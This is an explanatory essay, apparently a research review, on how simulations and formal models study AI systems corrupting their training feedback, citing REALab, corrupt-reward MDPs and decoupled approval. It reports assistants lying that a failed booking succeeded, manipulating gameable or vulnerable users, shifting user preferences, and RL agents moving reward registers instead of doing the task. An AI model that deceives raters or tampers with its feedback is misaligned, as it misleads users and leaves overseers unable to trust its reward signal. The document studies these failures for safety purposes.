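# Simulated Feedback-Tampering Environments as Models of Real-World Feedback Corruption

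## What feedback corruption is, and what a simulation of it is for

Feedback corruption occurs when the signal used to train an AI system departs from the judgement it is supposed to convey. Developers of chat assistants collect ratings from users, paid annotators and other AI models, and train the assistant to earn better ones. If the assistant can raise its ratings without doing better work, training may teach it to do so. Researchers often study the problem in simulation, where a program stands in for a human rater and the system can affect the ratings it gets. Whether the results hold for real users, annotators and automated graders depends a good deal on the kind of result.

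### A rating's path into training

Suppose a developer trains a chat assistant on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A user asks the assistant to book a restaurant table, reads its reply, forms a view of it and perhaps clicks a thumb, though many users never do. The app stores the click with the text of the conversation. The developer's software removes spam and duplicates, leaving a set of replies, each labelled good or bad and paired with its conversation. The developer trains the assistant on a batch of these examples, releases the updated version and starts collecting ratings again. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) built the experiments in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* around this loop. They point out that it attracts developers partly because users rate replies for free, while annotators have to be paid.

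The feedback channel is everything between the user's judgement and the label that reaches training. True feedback is the judgement the channel is meant to carry, and observed feedback is the label the system receives. Formal models use a corruption function to turn true feedback into observed feedback, depending on the state of the world. One such model is the corrupt reward Markov decision process, which *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) describes as a game where the reward the agent sees may differ from the true one.

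Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a score, called the reward, and an algorithm changes the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The policy is the rule by which the system picks an action in a given situation. For a chat assistant, the policy is the language model itself, which gives every possible reply some probability.

Preference data are records of which of two replies a rater liked better. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer fits a reward model to these records, and the reward model then scores new replies. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, give the usual form. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$, training adjusts the reward model $r$ to make

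$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

as large as possible on average, where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Reinforcement learning then pushes the policy towards replies with a high $r$, with a penalty for straying far from the policy it started with. Thumbs do not come in pairs, so Williams and colleagues used a different algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which accepts single replies marked good or bad. With either kind of data, the algorithm works from the labels alone. It has no access to the judgements behind them.

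### Four ways a rating can go wrong

Suppose an assistant tries to book a restaurant table, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. If the assistant reports the failure, it tends to get a thumbs-down. If it says the table is booked, it gets a thumbs-up. That rating is a momentary misreport, because the user still wants a table and would retract the thumbs-up on arriving to find no reservation. Williams and colleagues simulated this situation, and their model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

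A lasting change in what the user likes is harder to spot. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *REALab*, imagine a personal assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games. An addicted user is easier to predict and so easier to please, and the ratings go up. The ratings are sincere, so comparing them with the user's current opinions reveals nothing. They have to be compared with what the user wanted before the assistant interfered, which nobody can measure in a real person afterwards. When these papers were written, there was little evidence that deployed algorithms do this on a large scale. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, mention only as a hypothesis that social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to collect more "likes". Most of the large experiments on recommendation algorithms and political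 polarisation that Kumar and colleagues reviewed had found fairly mild effects, in both directions.

When a feedback record is altered, the user judges and clicks correctly, but the database ends up holding something else. An assistant with write access to its own logs could turn thumbs-down into thumbs-up, and a software bug could do the same without the assistant's help. The developer might not notice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) randomly swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on a share of the pairs in a standard preference dataset, then trained reward models on the result. With 10% of labels swapped, the models' accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% swapped, one model was still above 61%, where guessing would give 50%. However, random swaps partly cancel each other out, whereas a system that rewrote its own record would push every label in the same direction.

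Bad ratings can also come from third parties, without the system doing anything to cause them. Williams and colleagues note that user feedback is imperfect partly because some people want a chatbot to behave harmfully and rate strategically to bring that about. In the training data, a group's upvotes on every abusive reply may look much like an altered record. But here the developer has to vet the raters, because changing the assistant's incentives won't keep malicious ones away.

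### Tampering and gaming

Tampering means raising the observed feedback by influencing the feedback channel, which includes the person who gives the feedback. The assistant that edits its logs is tampering. Gaming means scoring well, without influencing the channel, on feedback that was a poor measure of the goal from the start.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) contains a good example of gaming. The researchers trained a model to write critiques and at first rewarded it for recall, roughly the share of the human critics' points that its critiques covered. The model learned to write too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The scoring software worked as its designers had intended, but they had chosen the wrong thing to score.

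Kumar and colleagues trace the difference between gaming and tampering to two assumptions that standard reinforcement learning makes together. The secure feedback assumption is that the system's actions cannot alter the feedback it receives, and tampering is possible only where this fails. The accurate feedback assumption is that the feedback supplied, before any tampering, expresses what the designer wants, and gaming exploits a failure of this assumption. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward model can in principle fix gaming, while tampering bypasses or changes the reward model. More careful ratings do not stop an assistant from rewriting them in storage. An assistant that learns from the ratings of the group upvoting abuse is at most gaming, since it never interfered with the feedback channel.

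Authors do not distinguish tampering from gaming consistently. They use "reward hacking" and "corruption" for both. Everitt and colleagues exclude gaming from "reward tampering", but *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) treats reward tampering as an advanced form of specification gaming. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) uses "reward gaming" for a task in which an agent that should water tomatoes can instead alter its own observation of them.

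The booking lie is a borderline case between gaming and tampering. If the rater is part of the channel, the lie is tampering. Williams and colleagues called it "feedback gaming" because they thought "tampering" fit deeper and more lasting changes in a person, such as changes of values, though they grant that the mathematics allows either description. Hahm and colleagues use "tampering" more broadly. In their experiments, a model attaches a bias, such as constant mentions of "AI", to its better answers. Raters honestly prefer the better answers, and training amplifies the bias along with the quality. They call this "alignment tampering", although nobody has deceived a rater or changed a label. It is closer to gaming, because the labels record which answer was better but not why.

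### Why researchers simulate

A developer with a deployed product has little besides the observed feedback and may recognise a problem only after release, as OpenAI did with the GPT-4o update it rolled back in April 2025. In a simulation, the experimenter knows the true feedback because they wrote the rule that produces it. The software of REALab, a simulated 3D world from the AI company DeepMind, can measure the gap between the value the feedback provider wrote and the value the agent later read, which no one can do with a human being. The gap still needs interpretation, because an agent can disturb the channel by accident. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to protect the feedback mechanism, and they advise considering corruption and task performance together and comparing them with a baseline agent's.

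Simulation also avoids harming people. Some of the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' experiments struggle with drugs or violent impulses, and the model learns to encourage them. To repeat the work with real users, the researchers would have had to release a series of half-trained versions to such people and collect their ratings. They cite cost and ethics as reasons for not doing so.

An experimenter can also rerun a simulation with the same user and the same problem, changing only one trait, from independent to gullible, to see what the assistant does differently. A real user can't repeat the test this way because they would remember the assistant's lie from the first run.

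The experimenter gives up the real rater. In every environment that Williams and colleagues built, the "user" is a language model instructed to rate each reply from 1 to 10. They also wrote the booking tool to fail consistently.

### Three senses of validity

Modellers in other fields have long had to say what makes a simulation valid. In *Validating Simulation Models*, Troitzsch follows the modelling theorist Bernard Zeigler in distinguishing three kinds of validity. A model has structural validity if its parts correspond to those of the real system and produce its behaviour in the same way. It has replicative validity if its behaviour resembles real behaviour already recorded. It has predictive validity if it matches field data collected after the modeller ran it.

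For the booking assistant, structural validity would require a simulated user who, like the real one, cannot see the tool's output and rates the reply immediately. To test replicative validity, a researcher could give the simulated user old conversations and compare its ratings with those of the real users. Predictive validity is more demanding because the simulation would have to forecast, for example, how many failed bookings the next version will report as successes, and a later audit of the logs would have to confirm the forecast.

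A simulation can do well on one of these and badly on another. Troitzsch describes a model of staffing at about 150 grammar schools in the German state of Rhineland-Palatinate between 1950 and 1990. In the 1950s most of these schools had either mainly male or mainly female teachers, but by the early 1970s their staffs had become mixed. The model reproduced this change quite well from simple assumptions, including that a school's chance of getting a new woman teacher depended on the percentage of women already on its staff. But the officials who assigned the teachers did not choose at random, as the model did. The staffs became mixed because the schools had started teaching girls and boys together, since most small towns could not afford separate schools.

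The same could easily happen with a simulated user. It might approve false booking confirmations because the language model behind it favours cheerful text, while real users approve them because they believe they have a table. The two sets of ratings would agree until the developer started showing users the tool's output. Real users would then presumably stop approving the false confirmations, but the simulated user might continue.

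Cooley and Solano warn in *Agent-Based Model (ABM) Validation Considerations* that a model may be correct while the data available for checking it are wrong or missing. Researchers who study feedback corruption should expect this problem, because ratings from the field record only observed feedback. These ratings can show whether simulated users click as real users do, but checking the simulated true feedback requires other evidence, such as asking the same person again later.

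### What each kind of claim needs

Cooley and Solano also hold that modellers should judge a model's validity by the questions it is meant to answer. Simulated tampering is used to support three kinds of claim, which have quite different requirements.

An existence claim is a claim that a behaviour can arise under stated conditions. Psychologists have argued about such claims for decades. *On effects that do occur versus effects that can be made to occur* (2023) takes the distinction in its title from a 1983 paper by Douglas Mook, who defended artificial experiments because finding out what can happen is worthwhile in itself. Williams and colleagues make the same defence, conceding that parts of their set-up are unrealistic. They say they want to show that harmful behaviour can emerge in plausible settings, not to measure how often it does. This requires structural validity only in the parts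 of the set-up that produce the behaviour. If real users cannot see tool errors and do reward apparent success, it matters little that the simulated tool fails far more often than a real one.

An existence claim is still less interesting if it holds only under narrow conditions. In one experiment that the 2023 article discusses, people rated food additives with hard-to-pronounce names as more harmful. Other researchers got the same result with the same ten names, but the effect disappeared with fifty new names. An assistant that lies only under one wording of the simulated user's instructions would support a similarly narrow existence claim.

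A failure to find tampering in a simulation also does not show that it cannot happen. Kumar and colleagues call REALab a "valid but incomplete unit test" because a training method that leads to tampering there deserves deep suspicion, but one that passes may still lead to tampering in the real world, where there are many more ways to tamper.

Often a developer wants to know only which of two training methods leads to less tampering, not how often tampering occurs. For this, only the direction of the difference has to carry over from the simulation to real use. Experimenters in other fields treat this as a separate task called "sign generalization", which *AExGym* (2024) describes as guessing from a few measured sites whether an effect is positive or negative at the others. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) also lists it separately from generalising the effect itself. A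 simulation can fail even this weaker requirement. For example, a developer might compare training on instant thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings with training on ratings that users give a day later. If the simulated user never finds out that the booking failed, the simulation will show no advantage for the delay, whatever real users would do. So a comparison needs structural validity in whatever the two methods treat differently, and enough replicative validity that the simulation ranks methods correctly where the answer is already known. The model trained in the simulation is also a stand-in. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) lists among its assumptions that an effect measured on a smaller model, or on one from another family, is the same for the model of interest.

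A rate claim states how often or how strongly a behaviour will occur in the field. To support one, a simulation needs quantitative predictive validity for the product and users in question, not just structural resemblance. The rate depends on how often real tools fail, how many users give ratings, and how many are gameable, meaning that harmful means can bring them to give positive feedback. A simulation takes these quantities as inputs. In one set of runs, Williams and colleagues made 2% of the users gameable, and the model learned to single them out. They chose the 2% themselves, so any estimate of real-world harm based on those runs would need a measured figure in its place.

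## Formal models and the assumptions they need

Every simulation of feedback corruption contains a rule for how the feedback goes wrong. In most experiments, the rule is part of a prompt or a game's physics and is easy to overlook. In a formal model, the modeller writes out the rule, so readers can check what follows from it and judge whether real users fit it. Two related models of this kind start from the Markov decision process, the standard description of reinforcement learning. In this process, an agent moves between states by taking actions and receives a reward at each step. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

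### Corrupt rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, added a corruption function to this process. Their corrupt reward Markov decision process is a tuple

$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{R}, T, \dot{R}, C \rangle.$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is a finite set of states, $\mathcal{A}$ a finite set of actions and $\mathcal{R}$ a finite set of possible rewards between 0 and 1. $T(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. $\dot{R}(s)$ is the true reward of a state, and $C$ is the corruption function, which may act differently in every state. The agent receives only the observed reward

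$$\hat{R}(s) = C_s(\dot{R}(s)).$$

In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. $C_s$ turns every true reward into 1 in the shower state and leaves the reward unchanged in the other rooms. In another example, a real agent trained on a boat-racing game circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same targets while losing every race. The observed reward in that loop was high, but the true reward was zero.

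The model treats the boat's exploitation of a badly chosen score and the robot's broken sensor as the same kind of problem. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) presents this breadth as an advantage because one framework can cover agents that seize their own reward signal, agents that avoid supervision, faulty sensors and several methods of learning from people. The breadth is less useful for working out what to repair.

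The main result of the 2017 paper is that if any corruption function is possible, no agent can be relied on to do well, however it learns. Any world has a mirror world in which the true reward of each state is $1 - \dot{R}(s)$ and the corruption function is $C^-_s(x) = C_s(1 - x)$. The second flip undoes the first, so the observed rewards in the two worlds are identical. An agent chooses its actions from what it has observed, so it behaves the same way in both. The more true reward it collects in one world, the less it collects in the other. For example, an agent that collects 80 units over 100 steps in the original world collects 20 in the mirror world.

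Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent collects and what it could have collected had it known which world it was in. They derive from the mirror construction that any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The robot cannot tell whether the corrupt reward is the one for showering or the one for baking cakes.

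Nobody thinks that all corruption functions are equally plausible, and the paper describes the result as unsurprising. The result is useful in practice because it shows that a developer who has only the observed ratings cannot find the corruption function by collecting more of them. Any simulation that includes such a function therefore rests on an assumption that doesn't come from those ratings.

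Modest assumptions are not enough to guarantee low regret. Everitt and colleagues assumed that designers had made some states safe and that at most $q$ of the remaining, risky states were corrupt. They studied two agents, one that maximises observed reward and one that treats observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, and constructed cases in which both perform almost as badly as possible. With 100 risky states, for example, each agent's regret approaches 0.99 per step, where the maximum is 1. The second agent fails because it cannot learn which states are corrupt.

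Feedback about states other than the one the agent is in does help. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent observes a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. It can rule out only the possibility that both observations are wrong, which leaves three candidates for the true rewards. If the agent can instead observe both rewards from each state, and it observes 0 and 1 both times, those must be the true rewards, because any other answer would require both states to be corrupt. In general, if at most $q$ states are corrupt, a majority vote identifies a state's true reward when the agent can observe it from more than $2q$ states. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* builds on this idea by giving a language model the extra data as a single verified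 record.

The proof behind the vote assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that it can visit every state it needs to ask from. This is possible for a robot that can step out of the shower, but it may well not be possible with human raters. An assistant that has talked its user into a new opinion generally cannot return to the state in which the user had not yet heard the argument.

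### Corrupt feedback

People give feedback through demonstrations, corrections and opinions about actions that nobody has taken, as well as through rewards. Kumar and colleagues therefore extended the model to feedback in general. They also separated training the agent from scoring it, although the same reward is normally used for both. In their scheme, an environment designer defines the task and how the agent is scored, and an agent designer decides what feedback the agent learns from.

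Their corrupt feedback Markov decision process is the tuple

$$\mu = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{D}, \mathcal{K}, p, f, r, \gamma, c).$$

| Symbol | Meaning | In the case of a booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | states of the world | the bookings, the tool's output, what the user wants and believes |
| $\mathcal{A}$ | actions | replies and tool calls |
| $\mathcal{K}$ | queries to the feedback provider | "How good is this reply?" |
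| $\mathcal{D}$ | possible feedback | a rating from 0 to 10 |
| $p$ | probabilities of the starting states | which user turns up with which request |
| $f$ | probabilities of the next state, given state and action | how the user's beliefs change on reading a reply |
| $r$ | true reward for an action in a state | how well the reply serves the user |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor, the weight on later rewards | how much the rest of the conversation counts |
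| $c$ | corruption function | what happens to a rating on its way to training |

The tuple omits the feedback function $\delta$, which answers the agent's queries, because the agent designer chooses it. One agent might learn a task from ratings, while another learns the same task from demonstrations.

Consider one time step, starting in a state $S_t$ where the booking has failed and the user does not know it.

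1. The assistant takes an action $A_t$: it replies that the table is booked. It also submits a query $K_t$, which in ordinary reinforcement learning is a request to rate the action it has just taken, so $K_t = A_t$.
2. The feedback provider produces the true feedback $D_{t+1} = \delta(S_t, K_t)$. A user who knew all the facts would give the false reply a 1.
3. The world moves to a new state $S_{t+1}$, in which the user believes there is a table.
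4. The assistant receives the observed feedback $\tilde{D}_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1})$. The contented user has clicked 9, so the learning algorithm works with a 9.
5. The experimenter adds the true reward $r(S_t, A_t)$, here a 1, to the assistant's score. The assistant never sees this number.

The true feedback depends on the state before the action, while the corruption depends on the state after it. An action can therefore affect how its own feedback is corrupted without changing the true feedback, as when a reply corrupts the rating it receives.

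The two assumptions that separate tampering from gaming concern different parts of the model. The secure feedback assumption concerns $c$, and it fails when $c$ depends on something the agent's actions can alter. Standard reinforcement learning is the special case of the model in which $c$ returns the true feedback unchanged. The secure feedback assumption is slightly weaker than that, because it allows corruption the agent can't influence, such as a channel that garbles one rating in ten at random. The accurate feedback assumption concerns $\delta$, and nothing in the tuple guarantees it. Kumar and colleagues adopt it to study tampering on its own.

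### Changing the judge and changing the verdict

In the model, $c$ acts on each piece of feedback after $\delta$ has produced it. Kumar and colleagues argue that this also covers the most worrying case, where the assistant changes the person who does the judging, because tampering with the function that computes feedback is no different from corrupting its output at every step if the observed feedback is identical in both cases. They use this to justify simulations in which the "user" is very crude.

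Suppose a user asks an assistant how to spend the evening, and it can suggest piano practice or an addictive game. At first the user would rate the piano 4 and the game 1. Some months later, the ratings used in training are 4 for the piano and 6 for the game. The assistant may have got the user hooked, so that the user sincerely rates the game 6. Or the user may still rate it 1, but the assistant has altered the rating software to add 5 to every game's rating.

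A learning algorithm that receives only suggestions and ratings gets the same data either way, so it makes the same updates and arrives at the same policy. The two cases are equivalent in what the algorithm learns, but only if any other inputs it receives also match. If the assistant also trains on the text of the conversation, a user who complains about games while the software records a 6 gives it different data from a user who asks for more games.

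In one version, the user has a habit that may make them lose sleep or money, while in the other they get some unwelcome suggestions they can ignore. The simulated agent would corrupt its feedback equally often in both, so a count of these corruptions does not measure how much harm the same behaviour would do to a person.

Detection also differs between the two cases. Comparing written and read values, as Kumar and colleagues do, would show a discrepancy of 5 for the altered software but none for the hooked user, whose click and stored rating are both 6. In a simulation, the experimenter can solve this problem by treating the original rating of 1 as the written value. Even if an auditor of a real product had that earlier rating, they would still have to argue that the user had not simply come to like games.

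The remedies differ even more. A developer can repair the software, which returns the ratings to 4 and 1, but this does nothing for the hooked user. Everitt and colleagues make a related distinction in their later paper on reward tampering. They separate tampering with the reward function, including the feedback that trains it, from tampering with the information the function receives, and they give different design principles for preventing each. The false booking confirmation is a case of tampered information, because the user's standards are intact and only their picture of the facts is wrong. Showing users the tool's output would correct that picture, but would do very little about a changed taste.

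The two cases can also stop being equivalent for the learner itself if it asks hypothetical questions. Suppose the assistant can ask, before suggesting anything, "How would you feel about a game tonight?" The hooked user answers 6. If the altered software adds its 5 only to ratings of games the user has actually played, the other user's answer is recorded as 1. An assistant trained on these answers would learn to suggest games to the hooked user and the piano to the other, even though the records were identical until it asked.

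The condition that the observed feedback be identical must therefore cover every query the agent might make. This is demanding because Kumar and colleagues include all actions among the permitted queries, so that an agent can ask about things it has not done. A simulation built to study ordinary ratings may give good results for those ratings but wrong ones for a training method that relies on hypothetical questions, as several proposed defences against tampering do.

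### Constant shifts and selective ones

How a corruption function distorts feedback matters more than how large the distortion is. Start again from ratings of 4 for the piano and 1 for the game, and suppose the assistant finds a way to add 5 to every later rating, whatever the suggestion. The ratings become 9 and 6, and the piano still wins. The same holds for longer plans. If $n$ steps remain, a constant shift of $b$ adds $nb$ to the total of every plan, so the order of the plans does not change. With a discount factor it adds

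$$b\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1}),$$

which is again the same for every plan.

Suppose instead that the assistant persuades the user that games are worthwhile, which adds 5 to the ratings of games only. The piano stays at 4 and the game rises to 6, so the ranking reverses. This corruption is nevertheless smaller in total than the constant shift.

The harmlessness of a constant shift applies only to choices made after the shift, not to the choice to cause it. Over ten evenings, an assistant that always suggests the piano collects 40 points. An assistant that spends the first evening tampering, earns nothing for it, and then suggests the piano nine times at 9 points each collects 81. Ordinary training therefore favours tampering, even though the assistant behaves impeccably afterwards.

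The plans must also be the same length. Suppose the assistant can finish a task now for 10 points or drag it out over three steps worth 1 point each. Finishing now is better, by 10 points to 3. If every step earns 5 more points, finishing now earns 15 and dragging it out earns 18, so a constant bonus on each rating gives the assistant a reason to prolong the conversation.

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, built a training method on the constant-shift case. They assume corruption of the form

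$$c(s, k, d) = d + c_s,$$

where the offset $c_s$ depends on the state but not on what the agent is asking about. In their method the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one of them and asks the supervisor for an opinion of the other, and it learns only from the opinion. They prove that, on average, each update is then the same as it would have been without any corruption.

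The evening suggestions show why. Suppose suggesting a game puts the user in a good mood, which adds 5 to whatever the user rates next, and the assistant currently suggests games half the time. If the user rates the suggestion just made, the piano gets 4 and the game gets 6, so training favours games. If the user instead rates an independently drawn suggestion, the good mood is equally likely for either one, so on average the piano gets 6.5 and the game gets 3.5. The piano then leads by 3 points, as it does in the true feedback.

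Persuasion about games breaks the assumption, because the offset now depends on the question. If the effect lasts for one step and the assistant suggests games with probability $p$, the piano's average rating is 4 and the game's is $1 + 5p$, so the game overtakes the piano once $p$ exceeds 0.6. If the persuasion is permanent, the game leads 6 to 4 whatever the assistant does next. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing and acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that the method can still avoid tampering if these actions are rare enough at each step. In this example, that is true only if the persuasion is temporary.

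A training method may pass a test in simulation because the simulated channel permits only the corruption that the method was designed to withstand. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge such a restriction in REALab, where feedback sits in movable objects called registers. An agent can permanently shift the feedback by a constant, or disturb it at a single step, but it cannot permanently raise the feedback for one kind of content, so their example of a user hooked on games is hard to represent.

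### What else has to hold

Even with a suitable form of corruption, both models assume that a true reward exists and that somebody can write it down. Kumar and colleagues note that the true reward may be efficiently computable only in simulation. For a real user, $r$ means something like "what this person really wants", and no one has a formula for that. A simulation can show that a training method recovers a true reward written by the simulation's designer, but it does not show whether real users have a reward with the same structure. That question comes up again under the objection from changing preferences.

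Accurate feedback is also a demanding condition. The method of Uesato and colleagues requires supervisors whose approval of an action already takes its long-term consequences into account. To rate the suggestion "try the Italian place instead" accurately, a diner would have to know whether the restaurant has tables, how long the taxi takes and whether the food is good. Hypothetical questions make this harder because the supervisor has to imagine the results of something the agent never did. A diner who guesses wrong gives bad feedback even if the feedback channel is uncorrupted.

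Tampering and gaming can occur together, as in Kumar and colleagues' example of an AI that manages an economy and earns its reward from figures such as unemployment and economic output. The AI might tamper by influencing how officials survey the unemployed, and it might game the reward by sacrificing something the figures leave out. An experiment that assumes accurate feedback can inform us only about the survey. Results do not transfer automatically between the two formal models, because the 2017 model counts both failures as corruption.

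A less obvious requirement is that the state include the user's mind and the information available to them. The corruption function gives one output for each combination of state, query and true feedback. Suppose the recorded state contains only the conversation, and two users read the same false confirmation. One clicks 9. The other, who has also had a text message from the restaurant saying that it is full, clicks 1. No function of the conversation alone can produce both numbers, so a modeller who leaves out what the users know has to treat the difference as noise. It is not noise for the assistant, which can influence what users know, for instance by discouraging them from ringing the restaurant.

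The basic model also corrupts only the feedback function's output and assumes that the function's inputs are intact. Real users often judge from bad inputs, as when they cannot see that a tool call has failed. A modeller can still fit such a case into the formula, as in the time step above, by defining the true feedback as what a fully informed user would have said. This gives the correct observed rating but hides where the error arose. Kumar and colleagues consider REALab more realistic in this respect because its agents can interfere with what the feedback provider sees.

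Finally, the corruption function has to suit the type of feedback. Kumar and colleagues imagine a supervisor whose news sources are inaccurate. If the agent learns from the supervisor's approval, the corruption may be severe, because the supervisor approves of things they would reject if they were better informed. The false news does not corrupt feedback based on the supervisor's bank balance, which doesn't depend on what they believe. One function can in principle cover both cases if the state records the type of feedback, but the modeller has to work out both effects by hand because nothing in the mathematics connects them.

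Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings illustrate the difficulty. Adding 5 to a thumb means nothing, so the constant-shift model does not apply as it stands. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (2026) uses a corruption function made for two-valued labels. An adversary sees each clean label $L_k$ and decides whether to flip it, so the learner observes

$$O_k = L_k \oplus c_k,$$

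where $c_k$ is 1 for a flip and 0 otherwise, and $\oplus$ denotes "exclusive or". The adversary may flip at most $C$ labels over the whole of training. Such a budget is a reasonable description of a few malicious raters with limited time. It is a poor description of tampering, because a system that has found one reliable trick can repeat it in every episode. The limit in the 2017 model, which applies to the number of corrupt states, does not prevent this either. The boat needed only one lagoon.

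Some researchers prefer to have the agent treat observed feedback as evidence and infer the true reward by Bayesian reasoning. They still have to specify in advance how likely each rating is for each possible true reward, because the true reward never appears in the data and the agent therefore cannot learn these likelihoods. Kumar and colleagues point out that many common versions also make the likelihoods independent of the state. This excludes tampering, since an agent tampers by moving the world into a state where ratings are less reliable.

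### Whose preferences set the standard

These models all assume that there is one true reward that corrupted feedback departs from. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) challenge this assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. People's preferences change, partly through contact with AI systems, and it may be unclear which version of their preferences a system should satisfy.

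The dynamic reward Markov decision process includes a cognitive state $\theta$ for the person, which covers whatever affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can change both $\theta$ and the rest of the world, and each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. In the main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each further exposure at +100. If the system maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is zero after two steps and positive from the third, so its best policy is to convert him.

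Including Bob's mind in the state, as Kumar and colleagues do, lets a modeller describe the conversion but does not determine whether the original or the converted Bob should judge it. Bob's case is normatively ambiguous in Carroll and colleagues' sense, because no single policy is best according to every version of him the system could bring about. A modeller who writes down one true reward for Bob is therefore choosing which version of him should judge the conversion.

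Kumar and colleagues define the personal assistant's true reward as the user's satisfaction according to "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". By that standard, the original Bob's view counts, the +100 ratings are corrupted feedback, and the formal model still works. Carroll and colleagues don't object in principle to privileging a single reward function if someone can choose one that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can do so in complex settings.

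Part of the trouble with using Bob's "prior" preferences is that he may already be a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns them. A system that sticks to them will then keep him one, and will pull him back if he begins to have doubts. Asking him again later may not help, because he will repeat what he said. Using "idealized" preferences is supposed to solve this, since a better-informed Bob would presumably not want the conspiracies. But Bob has never expressed those preferences, and he may never be able to become the person who would hold them. Carroll and colleagues leave such unreachable states out of their analysis and expect that including them would require further value judgements.

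Sticking to a person's original preferences can also produce bad results, even when nobody disputes what they were. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although being one would make him miserable. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even after his preferences change and he objects.

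The mathematics also doesn't determine which standard is right. If the numbers in Bob's example stayed the same but the system instead nagged him into exercise that he loathed at first and was later glad of, many people would side with the later Bob. Carroll and colleagues likewise note that a different story with the same formal structure can make the influence look desirable. They compare eight possible standards, including one of their own that accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person considers it at least as good as having the system do nothing. In the example of Bob and the conspiracies, the only policy this standard accepts is doing nothing. They conclude that each of the eight standards either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

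The objection is weaker for the false booking confirmation, which is hard to call good service by any sensible standard. Carroll and colleagues' formalism does not distinguish this case from Bob's, because $\theta$ includes beliefs as well as tastes. The cases differ because the diner would retract the rating on learning the facts, whereas Bob, once converted, might not.

A researcher who simulates lies about facts can therefore use the well-informed user as the standard without much controversy. A researcher who simulates changes of taste can also use idealised preferences, by writing down what the simulated user wants before the first message and judging everything against that. This is enough to show that tampering occurs in the simulation, as long as the researcher states the standard and readers can apply another if they disagree. A claim about how often tampering occurs is easier to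 dispute, because two researchers with different standards could count different amounts of it in the same transcripts.

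## Toy environments

The designer of a toy environment decides what counts as good behaviour. If an apple is worth one point, for example, an agent that ignores the apples has done badly. With that standard fixed, researchers can focus on the feedback channel. Researchers at DeepMind built two platforms for this purpose. In REALab, corruption arises from the physics of a simulated 3D world. In the older *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the designers wrote each opportunity for corruption into a small grid by hand.

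### Feedback stored in blocks

Most simulated environments deliver the agent's reward through code that its actions cannot affect. Kumar and colleagues removed this channel from REALab. Everything the agent learns from must pass through registers, which are physical objects in the same rooms as the agent. The agent can push, carry or throw them.

The main type of register is a pair of blocks, a base and an offset, and the stored number is the distance between them along one axis. If the base started at position $b_0$, writing the value $v$ places the offset block at $b_0 + v$. Reading subtracts the base's current position $b$, which gives

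$$(b_0 + v) - b = v + (b_0 - b).$$

Suppose the base starts at 0 and the software writes a reward of 1. If the agent moves the offset block from 1 to 6, it reads a 6, but the next write returns the block to its correct position. If the agent instead moves the base to −5, it also reads a 6, and every later reading is 5 too high because the software keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position.

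A program called a feedback provider stands in for the supervisor. It receives the same observations as the agent and can also read meters, which measure things like the current score from the true state of the simulation. Agents cannot read the meters' registers but can physically disturb them, so an agent can corrupt the information the supervisor receives as well as the feedback it gives.

The physics engine determines the corruption function, so designers don't have to specify one. The function includes ways to corrupt feedback that nobody planned, because an agent can move a block without touching it directly.

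### The Unlock Door task

Both REALab papers report a task in which an agent walks around a large room containing small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks the door to another room, where a large apple is worth 10 points and ends the episode. The best plan is to collect the small apples and then go for the large one. Kumar and colleagues describe the behavior of three agents that each learned from a different kind of feedback.

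The reward agent learned from changes in its score, which was read from a register. It ignored the apples, went straight to the registers and carried them off, because moving a block changed the reading by far more than any apple could.

The imitation agent learned from a neural network that already played well. The network wrote the action it would have taken into the register, and the agent learned to copy those actions. The agent collected apples and left the registers alone. It could in theory have jammed the register at one value, which would have made the demonstrator very easy to imitate. Kumar and colleagues doubt that the training algorithm encourages this, and they did not see it happen.

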